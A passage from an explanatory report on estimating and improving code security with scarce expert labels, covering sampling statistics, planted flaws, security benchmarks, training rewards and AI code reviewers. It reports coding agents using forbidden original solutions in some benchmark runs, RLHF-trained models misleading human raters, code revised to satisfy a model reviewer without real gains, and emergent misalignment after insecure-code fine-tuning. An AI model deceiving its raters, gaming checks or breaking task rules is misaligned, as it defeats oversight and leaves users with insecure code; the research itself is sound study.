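Suppose the team has time for 400 expert labels, or about 200 hours of reading, and that the experts make no mistakes. The simplest plan is to pick 400 changes at random and ignore the reviewer. About 8 will be vulnerable. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is √(*b*(1 − *b*)/*n*), or 0.7 percentage points. A team that finds exactly 8 can be 95% confident that the true rate is between about 0.9% and 3.9%.

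Using the same 400 labels to measure the reviewer's error rates and then correct the flagged rate gives a standard error of 1.5 points, by the formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). That is twice the standard error from the labels alone. The labels measure the false-alarm rate only to within about 1.1 points, and the correction divides by 0.75, which makes that error larger.

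Other studies have found the same problem. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models check one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, which gave 56 pairings. Even under ideal conditions, correcting the checker's verdicts would have taken fewer human labels than random sampling in only 6 of them. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many labels as random sampling. A checker that accepts nearly everything looks accurate when most answers are right. *The RAT* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that graded search-based question answering. The model had so many false positives that even large numbers of its labels couldn't replace a modest number of human ones.

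Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses the labels differently. It starts with the flagged share of all the changes and subtracts the reviewer's average error on the labelled ones:

estimate = *p* − (1/*n*) Σ (verdict*ᵢ* − label*ᵢ*),

where a verdict is 1 for flagged and 0 for passed, and a label is 1 for vulnerable and 0 for secure. A typical random sample of 400 has 26 flagged changes and 8 vulnerable ones. The average error is (26 − 8)/400, or 4.5 points, and 6.5% minus 4.5 points is 2%.

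This estimate is right on average however bad the reviewer is, and it doesn't require assuming that the reviewer's error rates carry over from other code. But its standard error in the example is 1.2 points, still larger than without the reviewer. The standard error depends on how often the reviewer and the experts disagree. They disagree on about 21 of the 400 changes, nearly all of them false alarms, and a count of 21 varies more from sample to sample than the count of 8 used when the reviewer is ignored.

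Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the reviewer's verdicts a weight, *λ*:

estimate = vulnerable share of the labelled sample + *λ* × (flagged share of all changes − flagged share of the labelled sample).

A weight of 0 removes the reviewer's flags from the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight here is about 0.23, which makes sense because only a quarter of flags mark real flaws, so each flag should count as roughly a quarter of a flaw. With this weight, the standard error falls to 0.64 points, slightly lower than with random sampling.

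Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Free Lunch* that, with too few labels, the method can do worse than the labels alone, although it is supposed never to. The team has to estimate the weight from those same labels, and when there are few of them it may choose a weight that makes the estimate worse. A random sample of 50 changes would contain about one vulnerable change, which is very little to tune the weight with.

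Stratified sampling uses the reviewer's verdicts earlier, to decide what the experts read. The team picks 200 of the flagged changes at random and 200 of the passed ones, then weights each group by its size:

estimate = 0.065 × (vulnerable share of flagged sample) + 0.935 × (vulnerable share of passed sample).

| Use of 400 labels | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| Measure the reviewer's error rates, then correct | 1.5 |
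| Prediction-powered inference | 1.2 |
| Random sample, reviewer ignored | 0.70 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.64 |
| 200 flagged and 200 passed | 0.47 |

Random sampling would need about 870 labels to match the last row. The gain comes from having experts read 200 flagged changes instead of the about 26 expected in a random sample.

Stratified sampling gives an unbiased estimate even with a useless reviewer, as long as cases are selected at random within each group. A useless reviewer only makes the estimate less precise. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested the same principle with several model judges. In one simulation the judges' errors were strongly correlated (0.82), and in another all the judges failed together on about 8% of the cases. The error bounds held in both simulations because people checked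 randomly selected cases.

### The flaws among the passed changes

About 83% of the variance (the squared standard error) in the stratified estimate comes from the passed changes, even though few of them are vulnerable. Each labelled passed change represents about 47 changes, compared with about 3 for each labelled flagged change. A sample of 200 passed changes contains 0.86 vulnerable ones on average. About 42% of samples will contain none, giving an estimate near 1.6%. About 36% will contain one, giving 2.1%, and the rest will give 2.5% or more.

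A sample with no missed flaws is especially easy to misread. The labels on the sampled passed changes are all the same, so the usual formula gives a standard error of only 0.2 percentage points. The team then reports a rate of 1.6% with far too much confidence.

Leaving out the passed changes would be worse. Suppose experts read all 650 flagged changes and confirmed 160 flaws. Under the bounds that Choi and colleagues derive, those labels alone would be consistent with any flaw rate from 1.6% to 95.1%. The range is this wide because nobody would have read the passed changes.

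An equal split isn't always best. Neyman allocation, a rule from 1934, gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. Here, labeling 126 flagged and 274 passed changes barely improves the standard error, to 0.45 points. But when Choi and colleagues divided GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence, some groups were very small. With 200 labels, an equal split gave a typical error of 4.56 points, while a split proportional to group size gave 2.46. A team doesn't know the standard deviations in advance, so *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) updates its allocation as labels come in and keeps sampling every group in case an early guess was wrong.

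Expert mistakes also distort the estimate most among the passed changes. If the experts wrongly label 1% of the secure ones vulnerable, they add about 93 false flaws to the 40 real ones and raise the estimated rate from 2% to about 2.9%. A sample of 200 passed changes will produce only two or three "vulnerable" labels, so the team can have a second expert check each one, or even confirm it with a working attack.

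### When experts find nothing

Suppose experts read 300 randomly chosen changes and find no flaws. If the true rate is *b*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *b*)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *b* is about 1%, so the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. In general, *n* clean samples give an upper limit of about 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. The rule also applies to the stratified sample with no missed flaws. Among the passed changes, the limit is 3/200, or 1.5%, which allows for as many as 140 missed flaws. Adding the 160 flagged ones gives a total rate of up to 3%, rather than 1.6%.

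Medical researchers use the same rule when a drug trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to consider how thoroughly the trial's researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients took part. Thoroughness also matters for security labels. If experts notice only half of the flaws in the code they read, 300 clean changes put the upper limit on the flaw rate at 2%.

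### Planting flaws to measure recall

Natural flaws are so rare that a random sample is a poor way to measure recall. An estimate of the reviewer's recall from the 8 vulnerable changes among 400 would have a standard error of 14 points. Finding 100 natural flaws would mean reading about 5,000 changes.

A team can instead insert 100 flaws and count how many the reviewer flags. If it flags 80, its recall on planted flaws is 80%, with a standard error of 4 points. The team can then estimate the total number of vulnerable changes without reading any that the reviewer passed. If experts find that about 160 of the flagged changes are vulnerable, the estimated total is 160/0.80, or 200. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes security teams that plant flaws to measure their human testers, and developers of AI reviewers also insert flaws for training. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) planted one,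 three, five or nine flaws in long files of clean code to see whether language models would find them all or stop after the most obvious one.

This works only if planted flaws are as hard to find as natural ones, and evidence from fuzzing suggests they can be much easier to find. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers on programs with planted bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. In 16 of the programs, the fuzzers together found 828 of 978 planted bugs but none of the 50 real bugs with CVE records.

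Bundt and colleagues suggest that the planted bugs were easier to find because they lay close to the parts of the program that most inputs reach. Some planted bugs also share a pattern that gives them away. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) notes that fairly simple techniques could find every bug in LAVA-M, a popular planted set. A reviewer that reads code won't have the same trouble reaching distant parts of a program, but it may well notice an edit that looks out of place. If the reviewer in the example found 95% of planted flaws and only 80% of natural ones, the team would estimate 168 flaws instead of 200. Removing the slash from a correct path check would make a better planted flaw than adding a conspicuous new function, because programmers themselves leave out the slash by mistake.

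### Estimating missed flaws from overlap

Two reviewers' findings can be used to estimate the total number of flaws without planting any. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 real flaws and another, working independently, finds 24, including 12 that the first also found. The second reviewer found 12 of the first one's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all flaws, the total is 24/0.4 = 60. The formula is *n*₁*n*₂/*n*₁₂, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of flaws each reviewer found and *n*₁₂ is the number both found. Together the reviewers found 42 different flaws, so about 18 remain. Biologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to estimate animal populations by tagging animals, releasing them, and counting how many tagged ones turn up in a later catch.

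*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains that the method assumes every member of the population is equally likely to turn up in a sample. But some flaws are harder to find than others. If the code contained another 40 flaws that neither reviewer could recognise, like the missing slash, the counts would still be 30, 24 and 12, and the estimate would still be 60.

Firouzi and Ghafari's scanner results give an idea of how large the undercount can be. For every 100 vulnerable samples, Semgrep found 54 and CodeQL found 34, including 30 that both found. Capture-recapture estimates a total of 61 from these counts, which is 39 too few. The estimate is low because the scanners tend to find the same flaws, and in capture-recapture a large overlap implies that few flaws were missed. Two AI reviewers built on the same model would probably overlap even more in the flaws they miss.

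More elaborate versions allow some flaws to be harder to find than others. They use the number of flaws found only once, since many single finds suggest that more remain undetected. In an example from *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), six rounds of testing found 12 bugs, 7 of them only once, and the model predicted 24 in total. No version can count flaws that every reviewer is certain to miss, so it is safest to treat the result as a lower estimate.

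### Training a detector on fewer labels

The same shortage of labels affects training. *When Labels Are Scarce* (Khalal, Fettal and colleagues, 2026) maps 46 studies up to September 2025 that tried to train or adapt vulnerability detectors with fewer labels.

| Method | How it saves labels | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model learns from unlabelled code first, for example by filling in hidden parts | Training can blur the details that make code vulnerable |
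| Semi-supervised learning | The model labels more code itself and trains on its confident guesses | It reinforces its own mistakes |
| Positive-unlabelled learning | Experts label only vulnerable code, and the rest counts as unknown | Results depend on the assumed base rate |
| Few-shot learning | The model practises adapting to new weakness types from a handful of examples | Results depend on which examples it gets |
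| Prompting | A language model gets instructions and perhaps a few examples, with no further training | Results change with the wording and the amount of code shown |

Pretraining could easily make a model less able to detect a flaw like the one in the download function. One common form, contrastive learning, teaches a model to treat slightly altered copies of the same code as equivalent. If the alterations include small edits to text strings, the model may learn to ignore the missing slash. Positive-unlabelled learning suits security unusually well, because a "secure" label often means only that nobody has found a flaw.

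In active learning, the model chooses which examples the experts should label next. Khalal and colleagues found it used mostly for related tasks, such as predicting ordinary bugs, though a few vulnerability studies used it too. *Total Recall, Language Processing, and Software Engineering* (2018) describes an early simulation on known flaws in Mozilla Firefox, in which a model repeatedly suggested the files most worth inspecting and learned from the results. The model could start without any labels. The files such a model picks are a biased sample, so a team can't use their flaw rate to estimate the whole program's.

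We can't tell from these studies which method saves the most labels, because they report their label budgets so differently. Of the 46 studies, 8 gave the number of examples per class, 6 gave a percentage of a dataset, and 11 used no training labels. Most of the others left the budget unclear. Five examples for each of nine weakness types is 45 labels, while 10% of DiverseVul is about 35,000, yet both could count as training with few labels.

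The test data is also a problem. The dataset the studies used most often, BigVul, has many wrong labels, and most studies covered only C and C++. Some methods merely replace labeling costs with others, such as longer training or more calls to a paid model, and few papers report those costs. Khalal and colleagues recommend that researchers report performance at several label budgets instead of one. A team could do this on its own code by training detectors with 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels and testing each on the same random sample, which needs its own expert labels.

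## Training a code-writing model when security is poorly labelled

A team can also use its labels to train the model that writes the code. Most such training rewards code for working and ignores whether it is secure. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares training sets for coding agents and finds that existing sets mostly base their rewards on functional tests. The largest set in the comparison has about 50,000 tasks, while the paper's own set, which adds security tests, has 679.

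### How a reward for passing tests treats a flaw

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task. A common form works like this:

1. The model receives a task, such as writing the `download` function, with tests it can't see.
2. It writes a group of answers, say eight.
3. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward.
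5. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with a positive result become more likely and answers with a negative result become less likely.

Suppose four of the eight answers leave out the slash in the path check, two include it, and two crash. The first six pass ordinary tests, so the average reward is 0.75. Relative to that average, those six each get +0.25 and the two that crash each get −0.75. Training on these scores makes crashes rarer but doesn't favor the secure answers, which include the slash, over the insecure ones that leave it out.

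It can even make the vulnerable version more dominant. In the simplest mathematical version, the model has one adjustable score for each possible answer, and a training step raises the score of answer *i* in proportion to

*pᵢ*(*rᵢ* − *r̄*),

where *pᵢ* is the answer's probability, *rᵢ* is its reward and *r̄* is the average reward. The version without the slash has a probability of 0.5, so its score rises by 0.125 units. The secure version has a probability of 0.25 and gains half as much. The more common answer pulls ahead although both earn the same reward. Answers in a real model share parameters, so the effect is less predictable there.

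Tests can also score the insecure version of a program higher than the secure one. PyMdown's path flaw arose when the developers loosened a check that blocked legitimate files in nested folders. A test for nested files would have given the strict code a score of 0 and the vulnerable code a score of 1.

Adding a security label to the reward helps only where the label is right. If code loses a point whenever a detector flags it, vulnerable code scores *r* − *f* less than secure code on average, where *r* is the detector's recall and *f* is the share of secure code it wrongly flags. For Semgrep on the hand-labelled samples described earlier, the difference is about a quarter of a point. More training could make up for this weaker incentive if the errors were random, but a scanner consistently misses any flaw it has no rule for.

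### Working code that isn't secure

In July 2026, Ilya Kabanov tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash) on 200 tasks from two published benchmarks. Checkmarx, which sells code-security tools, paid for the study but says it had no influence on the design or conclusions. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. Only 24% to 36% of the newer models' answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to provoke.

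Checkmarx's *The Weather Report* describes the 24% to 36% as a share of the working code, not of all answers. In that case, about 20% to 34% of all answers would have both worked and avoided the intended flaw. On either reading, most of the working code contained the flaw.

One of the two benchmarks, SusVibes, comes from *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and is built from vulnerabilities in real Python projects. For each task, they take the code as it was just before a commit that fixed a vulnerability, and delete the vulnerable feature. A coding agent then has to write the missing feature from a request that doesn't mention security. Its code must pass the project's functional tests and security tests based on those the developers added with the fix. Zhao and colleagues keep a task only if the vulnerable code passes the functional tests but fails the security tests,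 and the fixed code passes both.

The 186 tasks cover 79 weakness types. The projects average 236,000 lines, and the reference solutions average 175 lines. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet was the best agent at writing working code. It solved 57.0% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its answers were also secure.

One of the agent's failures was in Django, a popular web framework, where it had to write a function that checks passwords. The secure version performs a dummy calculation when an account has no usable password, so that every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version returns immediately in that case, so an attacker can work out which usernames exist by timing the responses. Both versions correctly reject the login, so a functional test can't distinguish them.

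Every SusVibes task comes from a case where a human programmer wrote working but vulnerable code, so the original human code would score 100% for function and 0% for security. The scores therefore don't show that agents write less secure code than people do, and they don't estimate how often agents introduce flaws in everyday work.

Later agents write working code much more often, but the security of their code has improved less. The *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* from Endor Labs, which sells a security tool for coding agents, lists results for 21 combinations of agent and model from February to May 2026, on a 200-task version of SusVibes. The last row below comes from *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026).

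| Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.4% | 20.7% | 27% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 93.0% | 28.5% | 31% |

The two Cursor agents that tied at 84.9% on function differ by a factor of two on security, so functional scores are a poor guide to security scores. But small differences between agents mean little. Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?* reports that SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet scored 10.5% in the first version of the SusVibes paper and 7.8% when Endor Labs ran the same combination. The table also leaves out the stronger models released in autumn 2026. *SecureVibeBench* (2026) found a similar top score in C and C++, where the best agent produced working and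 secure code on 23.8% of 105 tasks.

Some published scores may be too high because agents can look up the answer. Wang and colleagues examined 5,174 SusVibes runs in which the agents had network access and the project's full history. Agents found and used the original solution in 16% of runs, although the instructions forbade this, and one model did so in 40% of its runs. In training, an agent that copied the solution would earn full reward. AuraForge therefore deletes the project history, removes installed copies of the code and blocks internet access.

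Telling the agent what to avoid helps little. When Zhao and colleagues named the exact weakness type for each task, secure solutions rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, or 6 more tasks out of 186. Kabanov found that a general reminder about security added 1 to 8 points on repository tasks, while asking models to reason harder halved the number of working solutions. Requiring a written threat model before the code raised the share of answers that were both working and secure to 43–49%. A security review afterwards brought it to 47–56%. The extra steps used four to five times as much computation as writing the code alone.

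In several cases that Kabanov audited, the model's plan described the right defence, but the code it then wrote was vulnerable. Imitation of surrounding code may explain some of these failures. Vechev (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, reports tests on 20 pairs of C and C++ tasks whose surrounding code was either secure or insecure. Security differed by an average of 35.4% between the two. On 96 tasks to write a new web back end, insecure neighbouring applications reduced correct and secure answers by only 3.4%. When asked about their choices, the agents reported following other code in 76.5% of cases, yet they recognised the flaw they had introduced in 69.9%.

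None of these benchmarks shows that test-based rewards caused the gap. Human programmers wrote the same flaws without such rewards, and the models learned from human code.

### When training misleads the raters

Human raters could in principle reward security that no test measures, but they can reward only what they notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, using a reward that stands in for human approval. People then had a few minutes to judge each program. The share of wrong programs they accepted was 18 percentage points higher after training, but the programs were not correct more often. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed all the tests the evaluators wrote.

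The errors in that experiment were functional, and the models were small by current standards. The experiment doesn't measure how often raters miss security flaws in a trained model's output. But flaws that leave a program working should be at least as easy to miss, because running the program normally gives the rater no sign of them.

Le and colleagues found a similar gap between apparent and real improvement when automated systems did the rating. They had GPT-5.4-mini revise its code over five rounds using one of four kinds of security feedback. They then checked the code's function and security with hidden tests that none of the feedback systems had access to. The table gives the change between the first and last rounds, in percentage points.

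| Source of feedback | Code that the source called secure | Code that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks, with the results judged separately (FALCON) | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| A model reading the code | +16.0 | 0 |
| Security tests written by a model | +11.8 | −1.7 |

The reviewing model's verdicts improved steadily, but the hidden test results did not. This happened without any training, just from revising code until the reviewer flagged fewer problems. A team that tracked only the verdicts would have believed its code had become 16 points more secure.

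FALCON, the researchers' own system, makes judging easier by recording what a program does under attack. One model writes attack scripts without specifying the expected result, and an isolated copy of the program runs them. A separate checker then examines the record, which shows, for example, which file `download` returned. GPT-5.2 judged such records correctly 88% of the time, compared with 61% when it had only the source code.

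An attack script can also produce false evidence. It might open the secret file itself and then report a leak, which would give secure code a "vulnerable" label. FALCON discards scripts like this, along with any that replace the function they are supposed to attack. The filter rejected 11% of the scripts in the SusVibes runs.

### Training against a scanner

Several methods have used cheap scanner labels to make models write safer code. HexaCoder fine-tunes a model on examples created with CodeQL's help. PromSec doesn't change the model. It repeatedly repairs the model's code and rewrites the prompt until a scanner reports no weaknesses or it reaches its limit on attempts. Other methods train on curated examples but use a scanner to measure success. SVEN, by He and Vechev, learns a short sequence of numbers that steers the model when placed before a prompt. SafeCoder fine-tunes the model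 on a small security dataset mixed with general instructions.

These methods look successful by their original measures. According to CodeQL, 93.7% of the code from SVEN with a 2.7-billion-parameter model was secure, as was 89% of the code from SafeCoder. In January 2026, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues retested SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, using Python tasks with unit tests that check function and security together. They repeated the tests with instructions rewritten as informal, novice-style questions and, separately, with security advice reversed, for example from "validate inputs" to "disable input validation".

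| Method | Secure according to CodeQL | Passes the unit tests | Passes, informal prompts | Passes, reversed advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 4.8% | 3.1% |

Much of the code that passed CodeQL's scan didn't work. In one task, PromSec had to write a function called `create_private_key`. Its script generated and printed a key but never defined the function, so every test failed. Scanners often find no flaws in code that does nothing useful, and 60% of PromSec's answers didn't run correctly.

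The paper's headline figures, 3% to 17% secure and working code under rewritten prompts, can't be right as described. They are supposed to count only code that passes every scanner, a model's review and the unit tests, but they are higher than the shares that pass the unit tests alone. The unit-test results in the table are safer to use.

Tessa and colleagues conclude that the security methods damage the code's function. Their evidence is weak because they didn't run the untreated models on the same tests. These were small, old models that often failed even without these methods. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the largest base model they list for SVEN solved 18.6% on its first try without SVEN and 16.9% with it. A loss of about two points can't explain why 46% of SVEN's answers didn't work. The reversed advice is also an odd test of robustness, since a model that writes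 insecure code after reading "disable input validation" may just be following instructions.

SafeCoder and SVEN kept most of their scanner-measured security when the prompts were reworded. SafeCoder's CodeQL score fell from 89% to 86.3% with informal prompts and 80.6% with reversed advice, and SVEN's fell by about 9 and 13 points. This re-examination doesn't show whether either method increased the amount of code that is both working and secure. *Position* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate test in which SVEN's score dropped from 71.9% to 29.1% when the code also had to work, but it gives no untreated baseline for that test either.

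### Rewards based on attacks

Gains from rewards based on running attacks have held up better when researchers measured function and security together. Le and colleagues trained two small models, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, using rewards from a static analyser, from a model trained to score code security, or from FALCON. Every model learned to score well on the reward it was trained with. On hidden tests of function and security, the models trained with FALCON did best, and adding FALCON to either of the other rewards improved the results further.

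Le and colleagues made their reward deliberately lenient. Code loses its security reward only when a fixed rule confirms a violation in the record of an attack. If the outcome is uncertain, or no valid attack ran, the code keeps the full reward. They chose this because a false alarm would repeatedly punish correct code and push the model towards overcautious programs that don't work. However, a flaw goes unpunished if no attack exploits it. For example, if no script tries a sibling folder, both versions of `download` again earn the same reward.

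Wang and colleagues generate security tests for real projects and accept a set of tests only if at least one fails on the vulnerable code and passes on the fixed code. They found that tests written by the original developers often reject secure code that differs from the historical fix. For example, a test for the download function might require a `PermissionError`, even though returning a "not found" page would be just as secure. AuraForge's tests check for the effect of an attack, such as whether the payroll file comes back. As a result, the rate at which tests wrongly rejected secure code fell by 83%.

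Training Qwen3.5-4B on these tests raised its rate of working solutions by 19.7 percentage points and its rate of secure solutions by 6.2. Training on human-written security tests raised them by 14.9 and 4.4 points, so the advantage in secure solutions was only 1.8 points. If a solution has to work to count as secure, as in SusVibes, some of the 6.2-point gain may come from solving more tasks.

The gains also shrink on harder tasks. FALCON added about 25 points on short programs when used as feedback for revising code, but only 3 to 5 points in the full SusVibes projects.

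### Emergent misalignment from insecure code

Training a model on insecure code can make it misbehave outside programming too. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and receives code with an undisclosed vulnerability. When asked questions unrelated to programming, some of the fine-tuned models gave harmful advice, acted deceptively and said that AI should rule over humans. GPT-4o misbehaved in about 20% of its answers to a selected set of these questions.

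Models didn't behave this way when they were fine-tuned on secure code, or when they were fine-tuned on the same insecure answers but the user had asked for insecure code for a security class. The vulnerabilities alone therefore can't explain the effect. The model seems to learn something about the kind of assistant that would give a user dangerous code without a warning.

Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, proposes that the training method encourages the misalignment. Betley and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. A setting called the rank limits how much these can change the model. Cundy suggests that when the rank leaves little room to learn a new skill, training may instead strengthen a malicious persona the model already contains. If so, misalignment should peak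 at a middle rank, because a very low rank can't change the model much and a very high one leaves room to learn to write insecure code without strengthening the persona.

Cundy fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B at 18 LoRA ranks from 2 to 512, with three runs at each, and found that misalignment peaked near rank 50. But only about 2% of answers were misaligned, most of the effect came from two questions, and some misalignment remained at high ranks. These results weakly support the part of the theory about LoRA. The evidence for the persona is stronger. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a pattern in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, that could increase or reduce the misaligned behaviour.

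We can infer little about ordinary labelling errors from these experiments. The insecure examples in Betley and colleagues' main dataset all trained the model towards the same behaviour, whereas a dataset with some wrong "secure" labels mixes flawed code with a larger amount of sound code. A missing slash also looks like an honest mistake, and the security-class result suggests that apparent intent matters. A model that writes accidental flaws isn't necessarily misaligned more broadly, and the high flaw rates on SusVibes aren't evidence that it is.

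A systematic labelling error could be more dangerous. If a script swaps the labels in a set of paired vulnerable and fixed code samples, a team that fine-tunes on the "secure" samples will train its model to answer ordinary requests with undisclosed vulnerabilities, much as Betley and colleagues did on purpose. Reading a few dozen pairs would reveal the swap. The team can also check for misalignment without security labels by asking the model unrelated questions before and after training. If 2% of answers are misaligned, the rate Cundy observed, the team would need about 150 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

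## Using a model to review code

Review before merging is the next chance to catch flaws that remain in a model's code after training. Many companies now have another model do the first review, but that model also needs examples of flaws to learn from, and real ones are rare and poorly labelled. Early on, OpenAI addressed this by paying people to insert bugs into code. Most of the evidence on models that review code concerns bugs in general, and security flaws may be harder to find because the code still works.

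### Training a reviewer on planted bugs

CriticGPT was a version of GPT-4 that read a programming question and a model's answer, then wrote comments on specific lines. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how they trained it:

1. A contractor took a program written by ChatGPT and edited it to add a subtle bug.
2. The contractor described the bug as if they had just caught it in a review.
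3. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI didn't enforce this strictly.
4. They ranked four critiques of the program, three from models and one made from their own description.
5. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict such rankings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

The first two steps produce a label without anyone having to search for the bug, because the contractor who planted it knows where it is. The label also makes critiques easier to judge, since a rater only has to check whether a critique mentions the known bug. Raters agreed with each other more often when they had a bug description to compare against. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

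One published example contains almost the same mistake as the download function. ChatGPT's task was to write a function that opens files only inside `/safedir`, and its code checked whether the path started with `/safedir`, without a trailing slash. CriticGPT identified that similarly named folders and symbolic links could both defeat the check. It also flagged the function for opening files in read-only mode, though the task gave no reason to change that.

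CriticGPT found far more planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience, spent about 50 minutes on each program and could run the code. Raters preferred the model's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on naturally occurring ones. The natural bugs were easier for people because the set contained only bugs that an earlier rater had noticed.

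CriticGPT invented problems much more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also included more false claims, the usual trade-off between recall and precision. Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than contractors alone and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone, but they didn't find more bugs than CriticGPT. They often deleted its comments and seldom added their own.

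The mix of planted bugs also limits which bugs a reviewer learns to report. McAleese and colleagues noticed that CriticGPT learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the planted ones. If contractors plant many SQL injections and few faulty path checks, training could teach a reviewer to stop reporting faulty path checks.

CriticGPT could still expose wrong labels outside its training data. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor who read the critique marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second contractors marked down 6% of the "flawless" answers. Part of that difference may come from the critique's influence on the rater, but the "flawless" labels were still less reliable than had been assumed.

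### OpenAI's deployed reviewer

CriticGPT was given short programs one at a time, whereas a reviewer at work sees a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a larger codebase. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI built into Codex, its coding agent. By October 2025, this reviewer was handling every pull request within OpenAI and more than 100,000 a day from outside.

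Earlier automated reviewers usually saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 only that much, it found many serious problems but raised many false alarms. With the whole repository and the ability to run code, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Further training on code review improved the results again.

The download function shows why both kinds of access could help. A reviewer that can read the code that calls the function can tell whether `requested` comes from a stranger or from the program's own settings, which the changed lines don't show. A reviewer that can run code can also create a folder called `/srv/files-private`, put a file in it and check whether a request returns that file. If it does, the reviewer can attach the test to its comment as a proof of concept.

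OpenAI trains this reviewer separately from the automated checks it uses to reward code-writing models. Trębacz and colleagues consider it acceptable for the training checks to be over-sensitive, because no developer has to read their false alarms. The checks can also use information about the task that a reviewer at work won't have. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model may become overcautious if it optimises too hard against an over-sensitive check. Le and colleagues instead chose a lenient reward for FALCON.

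### When a finding is worth reporting

For the deployed reviewer, OpenAI compares the expected benefit of a comment with the time and trust it costs. Let *p* be the chance that the finding is correct, *S* the cost that a correct finding saves, *V* the cost of checking it, and *F* the extra damage from a false alarm. The value of reporting it is

*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F*.

This is positive when

*p* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

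Suppose checking a comment takes half an hour, and a false alarm does harm equal to another half hour of work, for example by making the developer less willing to read the next comment. For a bug that would take 4 hours to fix later, the reviewer should comment only if the bug is at least 22% likely to be real. For a vulnerability that would lead to 100 hours of work, 1% is enough. A detector with a precision of 21%, like the one in the first section, would fall just short of the threshold for the 4-hour bug, but its comments on the vulnerability would be well worth reading.

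The formula therefore seems to favour high recall for security. But at 1% precision, a developer would spend about 50 hours checking 100 reports for each real flaw, and most would give up long before that. *F* also rises as false alarms accumulate, because each one does more damage when a developer has already seen dozens. OpenAI gave up some recall for better precision, reasoning that developers will bypass a noisy reviewer. This is a reasonable default for a general tool, and a team can change it with written instructions for a particular repository. Code that handles passwords or file access is a good candidate for a lower threshold.

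The choice also affects how to read a review with no comments. The reviewer may have detected a possible flaw but not reported it because its confidence was too low.

Codex's reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. The lower figure could mean that more of the comments on Codex's code were wrong, or that people care less about improving code they didn't write. An author may also make a needless change because it's quicker than disputing the comment.

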